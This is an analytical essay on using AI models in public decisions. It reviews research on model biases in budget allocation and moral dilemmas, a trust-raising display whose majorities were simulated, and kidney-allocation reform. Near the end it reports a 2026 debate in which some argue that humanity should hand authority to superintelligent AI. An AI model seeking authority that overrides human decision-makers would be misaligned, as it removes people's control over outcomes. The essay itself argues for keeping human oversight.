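Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, set a task closer to real government. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 each divided the social budgets of Spain and Germany among 12 areas, six times per country, for a total of 48 budgets. The prompt included the total amount and descriptions of problems such as ageing and housing shortages, but not current spending.

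The table compares the models' average with approximate real shares. The last column shows what each area would get if a model split the money evenly across the 72 budget lines in the prompt.

| Area | Real share | Models' average | Even split over 72 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 40–45% | 15% | 7% |
| Health | 25–30% | 19% | 15% |
| Families and children | 8–10% | 6% | 8% |
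| Employment | 5–6% | 11% | 10% |
| Housing | 1–3% | 9% | 10% |

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest that the models reflect public debate, in which housing and jobs get more attention than pensions. The layout of the prompt may instead explain some of the pattern. Only five of its 72 lines concerned pensions and older people, and GPT-4o gave pensions 8 per cent. The models' shares for housing and employment are close to what an even split across the lines would give. The comparison with real spending is also uneven, because the real shares for these five areas and disability add up to about 94 per cent, while the models had to fund education, justice and the environment as well.

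Real budgets may be unfair, so a model that departs from them isn't necessarily wrong. But a government starts from existing commitments. In Spain, cutting older people's share from 42 per cent to 15 per cent would take over $100 billion a year from them. The prompt left out current spending, so the models could propose this cut without having to consider anyone's loss. An official who wants a usable draft should include current spending in the prompt and ask who would lose from each change.

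A single answer from a model isn't enough either, because answers to the same prompt can vary widely. DeepSeek gave health anywhere from 7 to 24 per cent of the Spanish budget, while Claude's share for pensions stayed between 24 and 26 per cent.

### Accepting harm to a few

Researchers have also asked models directly whether harming a few people can be right if it helps more. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) had 15 older models rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with statements such as the claim that innocent people must sometimes die as collateral damage if this saves more lives. Members of the public had averaged 3.3 on such statements. Eleven models answered consistently enough to measure, and nine of them scored significantly lower than the public. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 1.5.

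Models answer differently after talking to each other. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models moral dilemmas to judge alone and in groups of two or three copies of the same model. The groups discussed each dilemma for six rounds and tried to agree. Every copy rated how acceptable the harmful act was on a scale from 1 to 7.

The models rated harm as more acceptable in groups than on their own. Across all dilemmas, the effect was 0.31 in log-odds, so being in a group multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by e^0.31, or about 1.4. For personal dilemmas, such as pushing someone to his death to save five others, the effect was 0.59. If a model on its own had an even chance of rating such an act above the midpoint, it would have a 64 per cent chance in a group. By model, the effect ranged from 0.57 for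 GPT-4.1, where it was significant only in groups of three, to 1.65 for Gemma 3.

For impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves several, Keshmirian and colleagues found no significant change. Permitting lorries in a city is more like flipping a switch than pushing someone, so the effect may not appear here. The reasons for the shift also varied. Human groups shift in the same direction, which one study attributes to greater attention to consequences. But groups of Llama 3.3 also became more favourable to some acts with the worst overall results, so greater concern for the total can't fully explain the shift. Until someone tests decisions like the city's, an office that has several models discuss a decision should test the group as well as each model alone.

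### Where people are split and models aren't

*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 models with 1,649 people in the United States. Each of ten scenarios involved a conflict between two of five values: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. In one, a writer wants help with a satirical sketch that exaggerates stereotypes about men. Among people who answered consistently, 74 per cent thought the AI should write it as planned. The models chose this 30 per cent of the time, and the newest model from each of six developers did so 22 per cent of the time.

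Mitic and colleagues write that human majorities ranged from 52 to 74 per cent, that models chose the same side 87 to 99 per cent of the time in scenarios where they agreed with the majority, and that models opposed the majority in three scenarios. But in their detailed results, the models took the majority's side less than half the time in five scenarios, not three, although one was almost even at 48 per cent. In a sixth scenario, the models took the majority's side only 65 per cent of the time. In the other four, human majorities were 57 to 72 per cent, and the models chose the same side 87 to 99 per cent of the time.

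These scenarios concern how an assistant should treat one user, not how a city should divide burdens, but they show the risk of repeatedly querying a model instead of asking residents. In one scenario, 57 per cent of people and 92 per cent of model answers favoured safety, so an official who saw only the model's answers would mistake a close dispute for a consensus.

Newer models aren't necessarily better substitutes for people. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave several models questions that 150 people had answered for an earlier study. Each question described four pirates dividing ten items and asked one of them to judge his own share. GPT-5.6-Terra gave the same answer as the matching person 61 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for Phi-4, a much smaller and older model. The models tended to set stricter standards of fairness than people did. They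 almost never accepted a swap that helped someone else but left them worse off, though people sometimes did. A model that stands in for a resident might therefore reject a compromise that the real resident would accept.

### A system trained to win votes

In an earlier experiment at DeepMind, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues gave an AI system an explicit objective instead of relying on the model's tendencies. They trained it to design rules that people would vote for (*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, 2022).

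In the game, one player receives 10 coins each round and the other three each receive the same amount, which is 10 coins or fewer, such as 2 or 4. Everyone decides how much to pay into a common fund, which grows by 60 per cent, and a rule divides the result among the players. The system learned by trying out rules on simulated players, which imitated how people had played and voted. New groups of people then played under two rules and voted for one of them.

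The system's rule paid people according to the share of their own coins they had contributed, so a poor player who gave everything did well. It returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. It won 66 per cent of the vote against equal shares and 61 per cent against a rule that paid each player in proportion to the amount contributed. It won 54.5 per cent against a rule that was also based on the share contributed but didn't penalise low contributors in this way, and there was no reliable difference between these two rules in the most unequal games.

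Koster and colleagues trained a second system on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. In unequal games, it favoured the majority, paying mainly the three poorer players, who could outvote the rich one. But the rich player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less to share. Of the people asked to choose, 57 per cent preferred the first system's rule.

The majority in this game had a reason to treat the rich player well, because it needed her coins. The twenty residents on the freight road have no such leverage, because the eighty get cheaper deliveries whether or not the twenty cooperate. A system trained to win votes would therefore open the road all night. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority". They argue that it was less acute in their game, where the disadvantaged players were the majority, and suggest adding protection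 for minorities to the system's objective. They also say that their results don't support government by AI.

### Finding the point where a recommendation flips

Models behave very differently from one task to another, so a city should test its model on the kind of decision it plans to make. The city can't tell much from a single recommendation, because a model that recommends the full night route could be adding up points or just following the majority. It can learn more by changing the figures until the recommendation changes.

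The test should vary the loss and the number of people separately. First, it keeps twenty residents on the road and raises the loss each would suffer under the full route. Then it holds that loss at 6 points and varies the number of residents on the road, with eighty still living elsewhere. The table shows when each rule would no longer favor the full route.

| Rule | Loss per person, with 20 on the road | Residents on the road, with a loss of 6 each |
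|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Never | 81 |
| Sum rule | Above 7 | 25 |
| Priority to the worse off (square root, everyone starting at 10) | Above 5.4 | 18 |
| Smallest maximum complaint | Above 1 | 1 |
| Largest minimum gain | Never chooses the full route | 1 |

If a model switches to limited hours at a loss of about 7 and at about 25 residents, its recommendations resemble the sum rule. If it switches at some loss but ignores the number of residents, its recommendations fit neither the sum rule nor the priority formula. As Du cautions about similar comparisons, a match doesn't prove that the model follows the rule internally.

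Another test changes the number of residents affected and the loss per resident while keeping the total loss the same. Suppose forty residents lose 3 points each in one case, and fifteen lose 8 points each in another. The total loss is 120 in both cases, and the sum rule yields the full route both times. The priority formula yields the full route in the first case and limited hours in the second.

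The city should run two versions of the test, one with the table of points and one with a description in words, such as how often people would wake. Given a table, a model may just add up the columns, which it can't do with real letters. The city should repeat each version, perhaps 20 times, and look for the loss at which the model recommends the full route about half the time. The count will still vary by chance. A model with an exactly even chance of recommending the route will do so between 6 and 14 times out of 20 in about 96 per cent of such tests.

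Next, the city should change things that ought to make no difference, starting with the order of the options. When Mitic and colleagues swapped the two options, the models changed their choice in 3 to 30 per cent of cases, depending on the scenario. With four freight plans, the city needs only four versions of the prompt to put each plan in each position once.

The second is the wording of the objections. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) told three small open models to keep to one ethical theory, then asked them about the same moral situations in different words. In the worst cases, 78 per cent of answer pairs contradicted each other. Some of the rewordings shifted the moral emphasis, so some changes of answer could be reasonable. The city should avoid this by keeping the facts identical. One version of a letter might describe at length how a mother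 lies awake listening for the next engine. A blunt version would say, "Lorries wake me and my two kids four times a night. No." If the long version also says that lorries wake her and her two children four times a night, and mentions no other harm, the model has no good reason to treat the two differently. The city should rewrite the letters from the eighty in the same way.

The third is pressure. The prompt could mention that the mayor wants the road open, or that residents have threatened to protest. Neither changes what anyone would gain or lose from the lorries. A valid legal claim is different, because it could rule out an option. If the city intends to have several copies of a model discuss the plans, it should also run the test that way.

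Suppose the city gets these invented results:

| Version of the test | Loss at which the model abandons the full route |
|---|---|
| Blunt letters, full route listed first | 7 |
| Full route listed last | 6.5 |
| Eloquent letters from the road | 5 |
| Note that the mayor wants the road open | 11 |
| Three copies of the model discuss the plans | 8 |

At the assumed loss of 6 points, the model recommends the full route in every version except the one with eloquent letters. Good writing has the same effect as 2 extra points of loss for each of the twenty people, or 40 points in all. The mayor's note offsets 4 points of loss for each person, or 80 in all. If the city's evidence puts the true loss between 5 and 9 points, the recommendation depends on who wrote the letters and what the mayor said.

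A city with results like these shouldn't ask the model for an overall verdict. It can choose a rule itself, have the model extract the facts from the letters, and check the arithmetic separately. It should still test whether eloquence affects the extracted facts, since a vivid letter might lead the model to record a larger loss. It should also repeat the tests whenever the developer updates the model. Mitic and colleagues found that in five of six model families, the newest version gave autonomy less weight than the oldest did, so an earlier version's flip point may no longer apply.

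## Deciding, giving reasons and hearing appeals

Some residents will usually lose, however carefully a city tests its model and chooses its rule. The twenty people on the freight road may sue, protest or vote against the council, or they may accept the result. When people accept as legitimate a decision they didn't want, political scientists call it losers' consent. A resident can give this consent and still think the council was wrong. She may do so because she expects to win another time, or because she believes that the procedure was fair and that somebody considered her reasons.

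### An experiment in which everyone lost

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether hearing from other people makes a loss easier to accept. They had 181 people in the United States vote on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to reduce inequality, and strong priority for domestic job applicants. After each vote, participants saw a result that always went against them.

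In an earlier phase of the experiment, some participants had given an AI a 45-minute spoken interview about their lives and opinions. Some participants saw a display that placed each interviewee on a scale by how strongly a model predicted they would support the proposal. These viewers had to open three profiles, from low, medium and high on the scale, and could listen to recordings of those interviewees describing their experiences. Across the four conditions, 42 people had both the interview and the display, 48 had only the interview, 44 had only the display, and 47 had neither.

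Among people who hadn't given an interview, the display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of it by 0.77. Among people who had given one, the gain in trust was 0.53 smaller, at about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. If so, the display would probably raise trust least among the residents who have put the most effort into objecting.

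The display didn't significantly change how much people supported the policies, although they reported that their views had shifted somewhat. Their willingness to abide by the decisions rose by 0.34, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The interview increased how heard people felt by 0.51 but had no significant effect on most other measures. Its effects are also harder to interpret because the researchers separately recruited the people who weren't interviewed, and those who returned for a second session may have differed from them.

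People who had neither the interview nor the display learned almost nothing except the result, so nearly any explanation might have helped them. The experiment can't separate the effects of the voices, the picture of the vote and the background information. The decisions were also simulated, so nobody faced real consequences.

### Winning acceptance for an unfair decision

The people in the display were real, but the researchers selected them so that average support matched the announced result. Each participant saw a crowd that mostly disagreed with them about the higher minimum wage, so that everyone would lose under similar conditions. The display therefore increased trust in majorities that didn't exist. In a follow-up interview, one participant recalled suspecting that the percentages were false, then feeling reassured after hearing their own recording.

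A city that wanted the road open could do something similar without inventing letters, by playing recordings of housebound people who depend on cheap deliveries and leaving out the tenants who work nights. The twenty might then accept the decision more calmly, but each would still lose 6 points.

This means a city can't measure fairness by trust. It can still show people the experiences of others, since a bare result is no fairer than an explained one. To test a display, the city could show some people an honest version and others a version with a deliberate fault, such as a missing group of letters. If trust rises equally in both groups, the display doesn't help people tell good decisions from bad ones. The city should also publish how it selects the profiles and let outsiders check the totals.

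Some participants in Fulay and colleagues' study wanted more than a vote count. One complained that majority support was "not a reason", because it didn't show whether the policy would be good for business.

### Rough consensus among internet engineers

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, tries to decide by examining objections instead of counting supporters. It has no formal membership, so it would be hard to determine who could vote. Its working groups look for "rough consensus". *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) describes this as addressing every objection without necessarily accommodating it.

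The chair of a group asks whether anyone can't live with a proposal, and why. If the objection is sound, the group can change the proposal, or it can agree that the flaw is real but decide that it isn't worth fixing. The chair can then declare rough consensus even if the objector is still unhappy, but the chair owes the objector an explanation, and the objector can appeal.

Resnick imagines 100 people endorsing a protocol while a few warn that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the warning, there is no consensus. In another example, an engineer who has lost an argument recruits a hundred people to repeat it. The chair asks each of them for new information and gets no reply, so the proposal can go ahead against their wishes. An objection still needs an answer even if the person who raised it has given up or left. Two sides also must not agree to ignore each other's objections,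 because the finished standard would then contain both flaws.

In the freight case, the engineer who found the mistake in the noise forecast could stop the plan with one letter, even if the other 99 residents supported it. The city would have to redo the forecast before going ahead. An AI can help by keeping a list of open objections, attaching any reply to each and flagging those without one. But a language model can write a plausible reply to almost anything, so someone who didn't draft the reply should judge whether it answers the objection.

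The method works less well when an objection rests on values. Everyone may understand that the twenty would lose sleep, and the eighty may still honestly conclude that cheaper deliveries are worth it. If a chair then declared rough consensus, the majority would have decided how much the minority's loss matters. Engineers share the aim of a working network, so a chair with technical knowledge can judge their arguments by that aim. Resnick concedes that the method can be extremely difficult when large factions hold opposite views. A city can use the method to settle facts, but it also needs a rule for weighing losses, preferably chosen before the city knows who will benefit.

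### Rewriting the rules for American kidney transplants

In the United States, software ranks patients whenever a kidney from a dead donor becomes available. More than 95,000 people were waiting in March 2013. *The Kidney Allocation System* (Friedewald, Samana and colleagues, 2013) reports that waiting time had come to dominate the ranking, so kidneys that could have lasted decades often went to people with much shorter life expectancies. In 2003 the board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the waiting list, asked its kidney committee to review the rules.

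The committee first considered ranking patients by how many years of life a transplant would add, which is close to the sum rule. OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System* (2013) compares simulations of its successive versions.

| Version | Life-years gained | Share of transplants going to people over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Life-years from transplant, with national sharing | 34,026 | 10% |
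| Life-years from transplant | 25,794 | 29% |
| Matching by age and expected longevity | 15,223 | 46% |
| Matching by age | 14,044 | 45% |
| Matching by expected longevity (final version) | 8,380 | 52% |

The final version gave up about three-quarters of the life-years the first would have gained. Committee chair Friedewald and his colleagues call this perhaps the biggest compromise, which they made to preserve equity between age groups.

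Members of the public strongly opposed the life-years approach at a 2009 forum. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), an account of David Robinson's research, describes an objection from a patient with polycystic kidney disease. The patient had kept their kidneys working for longer through healthy habits, and argued that priority for the young would penalise them for it. The committee then considered matching most kidneys to recipients within 15 years of the donor's age, but dropped the idea in 2011 after the government argued that it would violate the Age Discrimination Act. The committee faced legal pressure as well as public objections, so it is hard to say how much the objections would have achieved alone.

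Under the final rule, the 20 per cent of kidneys expected to last longest go first to certain priority groups, including children, and then to the 20 per cent of adults expected to live longest after a transplant. Most other kidneys go to patients mainly according to waiting time. Age still affects the estimate of how long a patient will live. In OPTN's figures, 97 per cent of patients aged 18 to 25 were in the favoured 20 per cent, compared with almost none of those over 55. Some people objected to this during public comment, but the committee kept the estimate unchanged.

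OPTN set out the comments on each part of the plan next to the committee's response. The draft set a national antibody limit for patients with blood type B who could receive certain kidneys from donors with other blood types. After criticism, the committee removed the limit and let transplant programmes write their own policies. Eight comments opposed giving patients credit for years on dialysis before they joined the list. The committee kept the credit because it found that capping or removing it would disproportionately harm ethnic minorities.

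The rule took effect in late 2014, eleven years after the review began. Tessler and colleagues, who say the process took 20 years, use the case to ask whether AI could speed up public deliberation. An AI could have summarised the comments sooner, but that wouldn't have resolved the dispute over age discrimination.

A long process also doesn't guarantee that the forecasts are right or that people have noticed every problem. *New national allocation policy for deceased donor kidneys* (2014) used simulations to forecast that the median life of a transplanted kidney would rise from 8.82 to 9.07 years, while transplants would fall by 4.1 per cent for people aged 50 to 64 and by 2.7 per cent for older people. A later paper, *Burden of excess mortality after implementation of the new kidney allocation system*, raises the possibility that middle-aged recipients bore a disproportionate share of excess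 deaths after the change. Robinson observes that the argument about age drew attention away from geography. In 2017 a New York patient who needed a lung sued over the regional boundaries, and the network later replaced them with distance from the donor's hospital. OPTN (2022) asked the public how to weigh the criteria in a planned points system for kidneys.

### What the law requires

In Britain, the Gunning principles require public bodies to take consultation responses conscientiously into account. The principles come from a 1985 court case, and the Supreme Court confirmed them in 2014. The Consultation Institute's *AI in consultation analysis* argues that officials fail to do this if they rely on an AI summary that leaves out or misrepresents what people wrote. Officials relied on summaries long before AI, so using one can't be unlawful in itself. The seriousness of the error presumably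 matters. Losing the only four letters about cracked walls would be worse than miscounting hundreds about delivery prices.

The Equality Act 2010 also requires public bodies to have "due regard" to equality, so before deciding, the city must consider how night lorries would affect people with protected characteristics, such as disability and age. The Consultation Institute, which sells training in this area, warns that an AI-written assessment with unnoticed errors may not meet this duty. It advises officials to check AI output against the original responses and to record that they did so. These duties govern how the city considers the effects but don't set how much weight it must give them, so it could properly consider the harm to disabled tenants and still open the road.

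European Union law concentrates more on decisions about individuals. Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation has restricted fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If such a decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's consent, she can ask for a human to intervene and contest the result.

The EU's AI Act adds duties such as human oversight and record-keeping for high-risk systems, which include those that authorities use to assess who is eligible for essential public benefits. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An AI that decided by itself which tenants qualified for help with insulation could fall under these laws' rules on automated decisions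 or high-risk systems, but one that only summarised letters about a road probably wouldn't.

### Who makes the final decision

In November 2026, AI company leaders argued publicly about whether people should eventually give AI more authority than this. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Supporters argue that once AI is demonstrably better than people at preventing disasters or curing diseases, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare handing over control to giving up driving once self-driving cars are safer.

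Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to the Newsweek report *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Axios stood by its report. Mills had also cited Amodei's earlier remarks that people would want to hand "life-critical" decisions to AI but stay in charge of many others, even if they made worse decisions. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute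 resources according to what they judge makes sense to reward in people.

The comparison with cars works because nearly everyone wants fewer deaths, so statistics can show which driver is better. They can't show which freight plan is best, because even if a more capable AI forecast the noise more accurately, the sum rule and the priority formula could still lead to different plans from the same forecast. Amodei's distinction is also hard to apply here, because an AI that schedules deliveries is completing a task, but if it sends every lorry down one road, it also determines who loses sleep.

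Supporters of giving AI more authority can reply that officials make these choices badly too, and that a council could set the rule for an AI to follow. Letting an AI apply a council's rule is reasonable for frequent, reversible decisions, such as where to send today's donated food, if people can complain to someone who can change the rule. It is riskier for a decision that will affect the same twenty people every night.

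Keeping an official in charge doesn't help much if she approves whatever the AI recommends. The Consultation Institute cites research showing that officials rely too heavily on algorithms even when there are warning signs. The city could have the AI present at least two plans, with the losses under each, and require the official to write her own reasons for choosing one. The city should also track how often officials reject the AI's recommendation. If they never do, it should find out whether they have the time and information to disagree.

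### What to put in a decision record

A resident who loses should be able to find out why, and what she can do next. Suppose the council chooses limited hours using the square-root priority formula. Its record could look like this:

| Entry | Freight decision |
|---|---|
| Who decided | The council voted. An AI extracted claims from the letters, and staff checked them against the originals. |
| Rule | Priority to the worse off, assuming that everyone starts at 10. The sum rule would have chosen the full route. |
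| Objections accepted | The forecast now uses twelve lorries an hour. An engineer will inspect the walls before the route opens. |
| Objections overridden | The twenty lose 1 point each, which the council judged small enough for the gains to outweigh. The eighty gain 1.5 points each instead of 3, because the full route would cost each of the twenty 6. |
| Compensation | Each household on the road receives a yearly payment, which goes to the tenant if the home is rented. |
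| Appeal | Residents have 30 days to appeal to a panel that took no part in the decision. |
| Review | The council will measure noise and sleep after six months and vote again within a year. |

If a group used a veto to exclude an option, the record should also give the group's size and reasons.

The panel should hear claims that the council got a fact wrong, left an objection unanswered, misapplied its rule or violated a legal right. It shouldn't use the same model to check the letters, because a model that misread a letter once may misread it again. A resident who accepts the facts but thinks the rule gives too little weight to sleep needs a political remedy, such as a petition for a new vote. If the panel ruled on that complaint, it would be replacing the council's values with its own.

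The route should stay closed until the panel has ruled, because once lorries are running, closing the road becomes a loss for the eighty.

The review needs a test as well as a date. The council assumed that each resident on the road would lose 1 point under limited hours. If the measured loss is above about 2 points before compensation, and the other figures stay the same, the small route is the better choice under the council's rule.
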